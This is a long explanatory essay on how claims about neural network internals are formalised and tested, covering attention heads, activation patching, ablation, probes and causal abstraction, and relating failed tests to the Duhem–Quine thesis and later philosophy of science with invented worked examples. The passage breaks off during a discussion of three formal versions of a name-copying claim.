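# What a failed test refutes when a verbal claim about a model's internals can be formalised in many ways

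## Claims about model internals and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Engineers write a training procedure that sets the parameters automatically, so there is no specification of how a trained network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers therefore have to propose descriptions and test them.

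Most descriptions of a model's internals start as verbal claims, which are ordinary sentences such as "this head copies the previous name" or "the model represents the board". Before testing such a claim, researchers must decide exactly what it means, which of the network's internal numbers it concerns, how to measure or alter them, and what result would count as a success. If the test fails, the claim may be false, or one of those decisions may have been poor. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a network computes and what the usual tests do to it.

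### What a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a score for every possible next token. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026).

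The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vector at each token position then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a part called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

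$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream coming in, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream going out, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because layers only add, the vector at any depth is a plain sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the parts before it. That is what lets researchers talk about the contribution of a single part.

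Attention moves information between positions, which the MLP cannot do because it works on each position separately. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the incoming vector by three separate matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position only with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

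Queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it takes and how it uses it. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are completely separable. "This head copies the previous name" is thus two claims, one about where the head attends and one about what it writes.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To write a longer text, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole network again.

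An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between input and output. Activations have no labels, and their layout only partly shows what they represent. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. The neurons inside an MLP do have meaningful axes, but a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Where the network represents a concept, if it does so at all, is therefore part of the hypothesis.

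### Two kinds of claim

Researchers arrive at verbal claims in two ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one group that takes the network apart and asks what role each component has, and another that starts with a concept and looks for the components that correspond to it. The first approach produces claims of the form "these components do Y", and the second produces claims of the form "the model represents X".

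A recent example of a claim about representation comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) write of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "We find internal representations of emotion concepts".

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) summarises a claim about components, based on an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues, as "name-mover heads copy a name selected through interactions with upstream heads". Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The heads they singled out and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Another much-studied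 circuit contains induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text.

Both sentences are understandable but too imprecise to test. "Represents" has at least a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, someone could decode the emotion from the activations. On the strong one, the network also uses that information to produce its output. The literature has not settled on either reading. Barez and colleagues accept that decoding a property from the activations can establish that the network encodes it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Using refusal as their example, they argue that the evidence shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but does not justify saying that the model represents refusal there.

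The word "copy" is also ambiguous. A head might carry over the identity of whatever name it attends to, or only track which name has appeared twice. The two can give the same output on ordinary sentences, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish them. Each reading that is exact enough to yield a prediction is a formal version of the claim. Joshi and colleagues complain that questions like "What does this head do?" leave the target of the inquiry implicit, and most of the answers do too.

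### Reading activations and changing them

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. The standard tool for observing is the probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, labels each input for the property, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and trains the probe to predict the label. The simplest probes are linear and compute their prediction by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant. More complex probes have further layers between the activation and the prediction.

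High accuracy on fresh inputs is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, or it may be in a form that this probe is too simple to extract, so Barez and colleagues list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that researchers should not draw from a poor score.

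Ablation and patching change a model's activations to see how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from another input. In patching, the replacement comes from a run on a second prompt, chosen to control which information changes. The two methods overlap, and the terms are used loosely in the literature. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations carry the information that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs the answer if the component handles any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

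The direction of the copying also matters. Patching activations from a prompt with a different answer into the original run tests whether the network needed the original activations to keep its answer. Patching the original activations into the run on the other prompt tests whether they suffice to restore the original answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, neither result implies the other.

Researchers often test a whole circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which gives a faithfulness score.

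### A patching example with invented numbers

Suppose a network processing the sentence about John and Mary has one head of interest, H, which copies a name. At the last position, H adds 1.25 to the logit of the name of the person who should receive the milk, and it does nothing else. The researcher does not know this and wants to test whether H copies a name.

The second prompt swaps the giver, so the answer is John: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The researcher runs this prompt, saves H's output at the last position, and then runs the original prompt with the saved output in place of H's own. A fourth run, for comparison, sets H's output to zero.

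| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5.00 | 2.00 | +3.00 |
| Second prompt | 2.00 | 5.00 | −3.00 |
| Original prompt, H patched | 3.75 | 3.25 | +0.50 |
| Original prompt, H set to zero | 3.75 | 2.00 | +1.75 |

Patching lowers the value for Mary by 1.25 and raises the value for John by 1.25, so the difference between them drops by 2.5. That difference changes by 6 between the two unaltered runs, so the patch covers 42% of the gap.

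Whether that counts as a success depends on the test the researcher chose. Suppose the patch must cover 40% of the distance between the two prompts to pass. H passes when the runs are scored by logit difference. It fails when the same runs are scored by probability, counting only the two names. Mary's probability is 0.95 on the original prompt, 0.05 on the second and 0.62 after the patch, so the patch covers 36% of the distance. H also fails when the runs are scored by the network's top answer, because Mary still leads after the patch and the effect is therefore zero. The claim about H fails two of the three tests even though it is true by construction.

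Setting H to zero changes the difference by only half as much as patching did, because it removes the push towards Mary without adding one towards John. A researcher who had chosen the threshold with patching in mind would reject the claim on this evidence too.

The patched logits would also be the same if the head wrote "the first name" and a later layer looked up which name that was, because John is both the right answer and the first name in the second prompt. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher could save the head's output on "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle of milk to" and patch it into the original run. This would raise the logit for "Alice" if the head copies the name itself, or for "John" if it writes the position.

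All this arithmetic also assumes that no later layer reacts to the change. This is an auxiliary assumption, meaning a factual assumption that the test needs but the claim does not state. It does not always hold in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when the usual head is disabled, which makes the usual head look less important than it is.

### The choices between a sentence and a result

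Eight choices separate a verbal claim from a test result, and a failure could come from any of them.

1. The formal version. "H copies the name" and "H writes the name's position" are both ways to spell out "H passes on the answer", and an experiment can refute one while the other stands.
2. The concept labels. To train a probe for anger, someone has to decide whether the label covers passages that express anger, passages about an angry character, or both. If the network tracks only one of these, labels for the other may give a poor score.
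3. The alignment map, the function that says which activations stand for which variable of the formal version. In the example, H's output at the last position stands for the name. Had the network spread the name over several heads, a test of H alone would have missed most of it. Sharkey and colleagues allow for this when they write that a failed validation calls for better hypotheses or for a better way of dividing the network into parts.
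4. The derived prediction. If H copies names, patching it should push the output towards John. It does not follow that John should overtake Mary, because other components also contribute, and a researcher who predicts the overtaking has added something to the claim.
5. The intervention. Zeroing, averaging and patching disturb a network in different ways and by different amounts. In a probing study, the corresponding choice is how complex a probe to allow.
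6. The prompts. Patching detects components that respond to the difference between two prompts, and its results hold for the kind of prompt tested.
7. The score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, and where these disagree they put most trust in the logit difference. They still advise looking at each answer's logit, because a patch that merely damages the network can also move the difference.
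8. The pass mark. Circuits rarely account for everything; Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and concede that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing the number before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly swap a failed claim for a weaker one. That is a good rule, though it does nothing to make the chosen number the right one.

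Papers seldom state these choices along with the assumptions behind them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers, hand-picked to cover four families of methods, and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which the evidence would support the causal claim. Six discussed some assumptions in passing and four stated none. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full papers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise asks researchers to state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with what uncertainty. Without such statements, readers will often have to reconstruct the assumptions before they can tell what a failed test counts against.

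## Why a failed prediction does not name its cause

Even a paper that listed every one of its assumptions would leave open what a failed test counts against. Write $H$ for the hypothesis (and no longer for the attention head in the earlier example), $A_1$ to $A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions, and $P$ for the prediction. The researcher reasons that if $H$ and all the auxiliaries are true, $P$ must be true as well:

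$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

Suppose $P$ turns out to be false. Then $H$ and the auxiliaries cannot all be true:

$$\neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$$

With four auxiliaries, $H$ is one of five statements, which can be true or false in 32 combinations. The failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all five are true, and $H$ is true in 15 of the 31 that remain. These are counts of logical possibilities, not odds, since a well-checked auxiliary is less likely to be at fault than a guess. A researcher who knows that all four auxiliaries are true can conclude that $H$ is false, but that knowledge has to come from something other than the failed test.

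### The speed of light in water

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in "Physical Theory and Experiment", a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group of hypotheses. The best-known example concerns two theories of light.

Newton thought that light consisted of tiny, fast projectiles. Light bends when it enters water, and Newton's explanation was that water attracts the projectiles as they reach the surface. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it raises their speed in that direction and leaves their speed along the surface unchanged. If light arrives at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and continues at an angle $r$, then

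$$v_{\text{air}} \sin i = v_{\text{water}} \sin r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{v_{\text{water}}}{v_{\text{air}}} = \frac{\sin i}{\sin r} \approx 1.33$$

Light should therefore travel about a third faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory inverts the ratio, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, and in 1850 Léon Foucault did so with a rotating mirror, which turned a difference in arrival time into a difference in the position of two spots of light. He found that light was slower in water.

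Arago took such a result to show that light is not a body. Duhem thought this was rash. The prediction came from the projectile hypothesis together with assumptions about how matter attracts projectiles, and Foucault had shown only that at least one of these was wrong. Duhem thought physicists would "undoubtedly" have found a system of optics that kept the projectiles and agreed with the experiment if they had wanted to. Even refuting the projectile hypothesis itself would not have proved the wave theory, because other theories were possible, such as James Clerk Maxwell's later account of light as an electrical disturbance.

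"Undoubtedly" is a strong word, since neither Duhem nor anyone else had built the alternative system of projectile optics. A second example in the same chapter is better because somebody had worked out the alternative. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass should interfere with the incoming beam and leave light and dark bands on a photographic plate. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if it depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's assumption fits the result. Poincaré's alternative changed the assumption about what the plate measured. A researcher who has to choose between logit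 difference and probability faces a similar choice about what to measure.

### From physics to everything

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", which is the whole of science. On his view, we can keep any statement if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, for instance by dismissing an observation as a hallucination or by revising the laws of logic. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

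*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) separates the two arguments that people often combine as the "Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem's covers only hypotheses in physics, tested in limited groups, whereas Quine's covers every statement, tested together with all of human knowledge. Gillies finds Quine's wider thesis less plausible. In 1846 astronomers calculated the orbit of Uranus from Newton's laws and a fair number of auxiliary assumptions. They did not use the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey, so no mismatch in the orbit could have counted against it.

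For tests on neural networks, the narrower thesis is enough. A failed patching experiment puts perhaps a dozen assumptions in doubt, and a patient reader can list them. *Mechanistic Validity*, a website on how to evaluate claims about circuits, gives three possible explanations for an ablation that has little effect: the component may not belong to the circuit, the ablation method may be inappropriate, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism.

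It is less clear whether Duhem would have extended the argument to ablation. In that chapter, he treats physiology as a science in which tests can be simpler. A physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves carry the motor fibres can cut one and see whether part of the body stops moving but keeps its sensation. Ablating an attention head is much like cutting a nerve root, but backup heads mean that ablation still faces the problem. To conclude from an unchanged output that a head does nothing, a researcher has to assume that no other head took over. Gillies also thinks that Duhem was wrong to limit the argument to physics and to apply it to all of physics. Some physical laws, such as the law of refraction for glass, can be refuted singly, and physiology no doubt has hypotheses that cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific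 Theory* reports that later philosophers have tended to apply the argument to every field. It gives the example of a gene, whose effects nobody can test without assumptions about what the other genes are doing.

### Meehl's formula

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, wrote out the chain from theory to prediction in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990):

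$$(T \cdot A_t \cdot C_p \cdot A_i \cdot C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \supset O_2)$$

The dots mean "and", the arrow means "entails", and the part on the right means that if the researcher observes $O_1$, $O_2$ will follow. The formula has the same logic as the one with $H$ and $A_1$ to $A_n$, but it sorts the auxiliaries by kind. The patching test on the name-copying head fits this form easily.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the patching test |
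|---|---|---|
| $T$ | The theory of interest | The head copies the name it attends to |
| $A_t$ | Other theories that the derivation needs | A name written into the residual stream raises that name's logit |
| $C_p$ | All other things are equal | No other component reacts to the patch |
| $A_i$ | Theories about the instruments | The code replaces the intended vector, and the logit difference measures the preference between the names |
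| $C_n$ | The conditions that the experimenter set up | The prompts differ only in who gives the milk |
| $O_1$ | What the researcher does or sees first | The researcher patches the head |
| $O_2$ | What should follow | The logit difference moves towards "John" |

The right-hand side is false only if $O_1$ happened and $O_2$ did not. In that case at least one of the five items on the left is false.

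Meehl complained that in much of psychology the auxiliaries are nearly as doubtful as the theory, so a failed prediction is weak evidence against the theory. Interpretability researchers are better off in some respects, because they can run the same network on the same prompt as often as they like and check that the code replaced the right vector. $C_n$ and most of $A_i$ are therefore fairly safe. $C_p$ is not, because it excludes things like backup heads, which some networks have.

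### Is there always a way out?

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, objected in 1960 that nobody had shown that a rescue is always available. Suppose $P$ fails and the researcher observes some other result, $O$. To keep $H$ and still account for $O$, the researcher needs a revised set of auxiliaries, $R$, such that

$$(H \land R) \Rightarrow O$$

Logic guarantees that a useless $R$ exists, but not a suitable one. If $R$ is the statement "if $H$, then $O$", then $R$ and $H$ together imply $O$, whatever $H$ and $O$ are. Grünbaum therefore asked for a non-trivial $R$, and argued that its existence must be shown separately in each case.

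Two failed predictions in astronomy turned out to have different causes. Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune less than one degree from that position. Mercury also strayed slightly from its calculated orbit. Gillies gives the discrepancy, as measured in 1898, as 41.24 ± 2.09 seconds of arc per century, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody found it. In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's theory with general relativity, from which a figure of 42.89 follows. Nothing about the two discrepancies showed in advance that one required a new planet and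 the other a new theory.

Grünbaum also claimed to have a counterexample from geometry, a hypothesis that no revision of the auxiliaries could save. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that the counterexample does not work. Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, objects that the view Grünbaum attacked was more like Quine's than Duhem's. Even if both criticisms are right, anyone who wants to save a hypothesis by blaming an auxiliary still has to find a revision of the auxiliaries that saves it.

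When a prediction about a neural network fails, researchers can sometimes test the explanation offered to save the claim. Suppose someone claims that a head adds 1.25 to the logit of "Mary", sets the head to zero, and finds that the logit stays at 5.00. The obvious defence is that a backup head made up the loss. Layers only add to the network's running sum, so if the head did supply 1.25, the other contributions to the logit must have risen by 1.25 in total (with the final rescaling step held fixed). The researcher can add them up to check. If none of them has changed, there was no backup and the claim is false. Le Verrier could not check every object near the Sun in this way, but a researcher can record every activation in the network.

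### Possible and reasonable

Even when a claim can be rescued from a failed prediction, the rescue may be a poor one. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan accuses Quine's followers, and at times Quine, of treating whatever is logically possible as reasonable. The claim that "one may hold on to any theory whatever the evidence" is true but uninteresting if it means only that people are capable of doing so, and Laudan finds no argument that doing so is always rational. Quine considered only the rule that scientists should reject a theory with a known false prediction. To show that evidence never decides between theories, he would also have had to examine the other rules for weighing evidence.

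Laudan also distinguishes two ways to reconcile a theory with an awkward result. A defender can make the theory merely compatible with the result, or make it part of a set of statements that implies the result. Compatibility is easy to achieve after a failed ablation, because the researcher can drop the assumption that no other head took over. The claim about the head then no longer implies that the logit should fall, so the result doesn't contradict it. But this shows only that the claim might still be true, which was never in dispute, and doesn't explain why the logit didn't fall. To explain that, the researcher has to name the backup head and show that its contribution rose by the missing amount. Grünbaum's objection concerns this more demanding kind of reconciliation.

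Duhem would have agreed with much of this. Logic did not force the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to give up the projectile theory of light after Foucault's experiment, but holding out any longer would have shown a lack of what the chapter calls good sense. Good sense is not a method, however. Gillies thinks that appealing to it raises a problem rather than solving one, and points out that Duhem himself, as a physicist, rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity. Later philosophers tried to replace good sense with something more explicit, such as Imre Lakatos's test of whether a change made to rescue a theory predicts anything new, or a calculation with probabilities.

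### Assumptions that are false but good enough

The logic so far treats every auxiliary as a premise that is either true or false. If researchers already know that $A_1$ is false, they learn nothing new from the conclusion that $H$ or at least one auxiliary is false, so the failed prediction gives them no evidence about $H$. Hardly any auxiliary in interpretability is strictly true. For example, replacing an activation with an average nearly always disturbs something besides the component of interest. The strict view therefore has the unwelcome result that hardly any failed test could count against any claim.

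Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, argues that auxiliaries are usually more like instruments than premises, and that what matters about an instrument is whether it is reliable for the job. One example is the use of pendulums to test Newton's theory of gravity against that of Christiaan Huygens. The two theories have different consequences for the shape of the Earth, and so for how gravity varies from place to place. Experimenters measured gravity with the formula

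$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 l}{T^2}$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the pendulum and $T$ is the time of one full swing. The formula is false, because it ignores how wide the swing is. For a swing of 5 degrees to either side the error is about 0.1%, and for 20 degrees it is about 1.5%. Gravity at the poles is only about 0.5% stronger than at the equator, so a careless experimenter could have swamped the effect. Huygens told the experimenters to keep the swings small. If they had believed that the formula was simply true, there would have been no reason to bother.

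In Dethier's other example, the test can detect an effect only if one of the model's assumptions is false. Many genes come in two variants, and each individual inherits one copy from each parent. If the variants have frequencies $p$ and $q$, a standard model in genetics gives the share of individuals with one of each as $2pq$, which is half when the variants are equally common. The model assumes, among other things, an infinite population and no natural selection. Biologists use it to test whether individuals with one of each variant have an advantage, by looking for more of them than the model predicts. If they do have an advantage, the assumption of no selection is false, and the mismatch with the model's prediction is evidence of that advantage.

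This is a good reason not to dismiss a failed test merely because one of its assumptions is an idealisation. But it changes the logic less than it seems to, because one can rewrite each auxiliary as a statement about reliability, such as "on these prompts, the patch shifts the logit difference by no more than 0.1 through side effects". That statement is either true or false, so the argument runs as before. It is also more useful than the idealisation. Suppose the claim predicts a drop of 2.5 and the researcher measures a drop of 0.3. Side effects of at most 0.1 cannot account for a shortfall of 2.2, so something else must be at fault, even though "the patch disturbs nothing else" is false.

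Dethier accepts that a test checks the hypothesis and the tools together, but holds that how far one can separate them varies from case to case. A researcher can try the tool on a case where the answer is known, or repeat the test with a different tool. Both are routine options for anyone who can experiment on a network.

### Why a formal version is not an auxiliary

In all of these examples, $H$ is exact enough to imply a prediction. A verbal claim is usually not. Call the sentence $S$ and a formal version of it $V$. What the researcher tests is

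$$(V \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

and $S$ does not appear in the formula. Somebody has to decide that $V$ is what $S$ says.

In an invented example, a small network reads strings of letters and brackets, and layer 3 produces one number at each position. A researcher writes, "Layer 3 counts the open brackets." This could mean at least three things.

- Total: the number equals how many opening brackets there have been so far.
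- Depth: the number equals how many brackets are still waiting to be closed.
- Shallow depth: the number equals how many brackets are still waiting to be closed, whenever there are three or fewer.

The test also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the researcher's code reads the number at the right position. The researcher can check this. But whether "open" means "opened so far" or "still open" is a question about what the sentence means, so recording every activation in the network would not help answer it.

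The two kinds of fault also have different consequences. If the code read the wrong position, the test was invalid, so the researcher withdraws the result, fixes the code and tests the same version again. If the test was sound but the researcher had the wrong version in mind, the result stands. Total is false, and a test of depth would test a different hypothesis.

Duhem describes a very similar problem in mechanics. According to the principle of inertia, a body left to itself moves in a straight line at constant speed. But one can observe motion only relative to a reference point, so this sentence has no definite content until someone chooses one. Choosing the Earth, the Sun or the fixed stars gives three different laws, and observation can contradict each of them. But someone who chooses a new reference point after every contradiction can keep the sentence for ever. Duhem calls this a loophole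 that is impossible to stop.

Laudan objects to moves like this with an example. Someone says that there are brick houses on Elm Street, finds none, and then announces that "Elm Street" refers to Oak Street, which does have some. That person has kept the words but abandoned the original claim. The objection is fair when the words had a settled meaning beforehand, as street names do. It is less clearly fair to the researcher who moves from total to depth, because "counts the open brackets" may never have had a settled meaning. Unsettled meanings are common in interpretability. Joshi and colleagues note that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

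A deeper objection to the distinction comes from Quine, who thought it nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on fact. If he was right, we cannot in general say whether a sentence failed because of what it meant or because of how the world is. The distinction needed here is more modest. A researcher writes down a formula for "total" before the test, and the formula concerns numbers stored in a computer. Doing this does not require any statement to be true by virtue of meaning alone.

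Still, a claim that a test can refute may later become true by definition. In Duhem's example, "free fall" ordinarily means falling with nothing in the way, but in the physicist's theory it means falling with constant acceleration. When a fall turns out not to have constant acceleration, the physicist can revise the theory or say that the fall was not really free, perhaps because of air resistance. The same could happen to "name-copying head". If researchers come to use the phrase for any head that passes a certain copying test, a head that fails the test will not count as a name-copying head, so its failure will no longer refute anything.

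### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose now that every auxiliary holds. The code is correct, the numbers are exact, and the researcher tries three strings.

| String | Total predicts | Depth predicts | Shallow depth predicts | Layer 3 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((a` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `(a)(b)(c` | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `((((a` | 4 | 4 | no prediction | 3 |

The result on the second string refutes the total version of the claim, and the result on the third refutes the depth version. The shallow-depth version fits the results on all three strings. Whether these results refute the sentence "Layer 3 counts the open brackets" depends on how the truth of that sentence is related to the truth of its versions.

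**Any version will do.** On this reading the sentence is true if at least one admissible version is true:

$$S \Leftrightarrow (V_{\text{total}} \lor V_{\text{depth}} \lor V_{\text{shallow}})$$

The failure of the total version refutes only that version. The sentence is false only if every version is false, and here the shallow depth version is true. Not every version needs its own test, because some versions imply others. If layer 3 gives the right depth for every string, it gives the right depth for shallow strings. A failure of shallow depth would therefore have refuted depth as well, so only total and shallow depth need testing. More generally, one failure refutes the whole sentence only when every other admissible version implies the version that failed. Someone who wants to refute a loosely worded claim should therefore start with its weakest version.

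**One version is intended.** Here the sentence means whatever its author meant. If the author meant depth, the failure of total on the second string is irrelevant, but the third string refutes the sentence. If the author meant shallow depth, the sentence stands. A version's failure refutes the sentence if the author intended that version or one that implies it.

Often nobody but the author knows which version was intended. After total fails, a reader can then conclude only that

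$$\neg S \;\lor\; (S \text{ does not mean total})$$

The second part is, in a way, one more auxiliary assumption that might be false. But it is about what the author meant, so no further experiment on the network will settle it. The reader has to look for a definition in the paper or ask the author. Sometimes the author had nothing so definite in mind, in which case there is no intended version to discover and this reading does not apply.

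**Every version must hold.** On the strictest reading the sentence is true only if all its admissible versions are:

$$S \Rightarrow (V_{\text{total}} \land V_{\text{depth}} \land V_{\text{shallow}})$$

The second string is now enough to show that the sentence is not true. It does not show that layer 3 does nothing like counting, since shallow depth is still true. Nor does it establish the opposite sentence, "Layer 3 does not count the open brackets", because by the same standard that would require every version of the original to be false. Some philosophers of vagueness take this approach, called supervaluationism, and say that a sentence true on some versions and false on others is neither true nor false.

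A reading that makes the sentence easier to refute also makes it harder to establish. The success of shallow depth proves the sentence if any version will do, but proves very little if every version must hold. Changing readings halfway can therefore cause errors. Suppose a researcher finds that shallow depth passes and reports that layer 3 counts the open brackets, which is correct if any version will do. An engineer who takes the report to mean that every version holds then relies on it for strings nested ten deep, as though depth had passed too. Neither has made a mistake by their own reading, but the network will still miscount the brackets in those strings.

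Another weakness of the any-version reading is that it allows refutation only if the list of admissible versions is closed. Otherwise it has the same loophole as the principle of inertia. Mechanistic Validity gives an example in which a researcher explains a low faithfulness score by saying that "the circuit is distributed". The website's remedy is to fix the metric, dataset and pass mark in advance. Fixing those three would not have helped with the brackets, where the numbers were exact and the dispute was about the word "open". The researcher should also write down beforehand which versions count and how many of them have to be true. If "the circuit is distributed" is on that list, it needs its own test; otherwise it is a new claim, and the old one has failed.

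## How one sentence becomes many formal hypotheses

In the bracket example, a formula for a single number was enough to state each version of the claim. Most claims about components need more than that. For example, "This head copies a name" implies how the network would behave if the head had picked up a different name, and a formal version has to specify that behaviour.

The standard framework for formalising such claims is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know every causal fact about a network, because they have all its parameters and can calculate any activation. But they lack a description simple enough to understand. Causal abstraction specifies when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what the network does.

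### From an algorithm to a score

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule for calculating it from the others. XOR is a convenient example. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it is

$$P = A \text{ or } B, \qquad Q = \text{not }(A \text{ and } B), \qquad \text{output} = P \text{ and } Q$$

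The researcher then chooses an alignment map. For instance, neuron 1 might stand for $P$, with an activation above 0.5 counting as 1 and anything lower as 0.

The test is an interchange intervention, which patches the network and makes a matching change to the algorithm. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the algorithm and the network on the source to get the value of $P$ and the activation of neuron 1. They then run both on the base, with $P$ and neuron 1 set to their values from the source, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output.

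Suppose the base input is (0,0) and the source input is (0,1). On the base, $P$ is 0 and $Q$ is 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. On the source, $P$ is 1. Putting that value into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1, which is the wrong answer for (0,0). If neuron 1 stands for $P$, the network should also output 1 when neuron 1's value from the source run is put into the base run. Knowing that the network computes XOR isn't enough to predict this.

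Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{Alg}_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) = \text{Net}_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible inputs, $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source and $N$ is the neuron. The bold 1 equals one when the outputs match and zero when they don't. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. A perfect score is 1, but a useless map can score well above 0. If neuron 1 had no effect on the output, the patched network would always give the right answer for the base, which matches the algorithm's prediction on 11 of the 16 pairs. A score of 0.69 would therefore be no evidence for the map.

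Large networks have too many inputs to check completely, so researchers sample pairs at random. A variable can also correspond to a pattern across many neurons, but an unrestricted map between variables and neurons can make very unlikely algorithms fit. Geiger and colleagues show that this framework includes ablation, patching and causal scrubbing, which swaps activations wherever the hypothesis implies that a swap should not matter.

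Geiger and colleagues think claims about networks can meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification" because researchers can measure and set every activation exactly. A claim can meet that standard if it specifies an algorithm and how the algorithm's variables map to the network's activations. Researchers can't compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a sentence that doesn't specify both.

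### A name-copying head in three versions

Someone might say "This head copies the recipient's name" about a head in a network that completes the earlier prompt about John, Mary and the milk. Here are three formal versions of that sentence.

- Name: the variable is the recipient's name. It is in this head's output at the last position, for any pair of names.
- Order: the variable is whether the recipient came first or second in the opening pair. It is in the same output, again for any pair of names, and a later layer looks up the name.
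- Shared: the variable is the recipient's name, but it is in the combined output of this head and a second one, and changing only one of them leaves the answer as it was. This version covers only names that are a single token.

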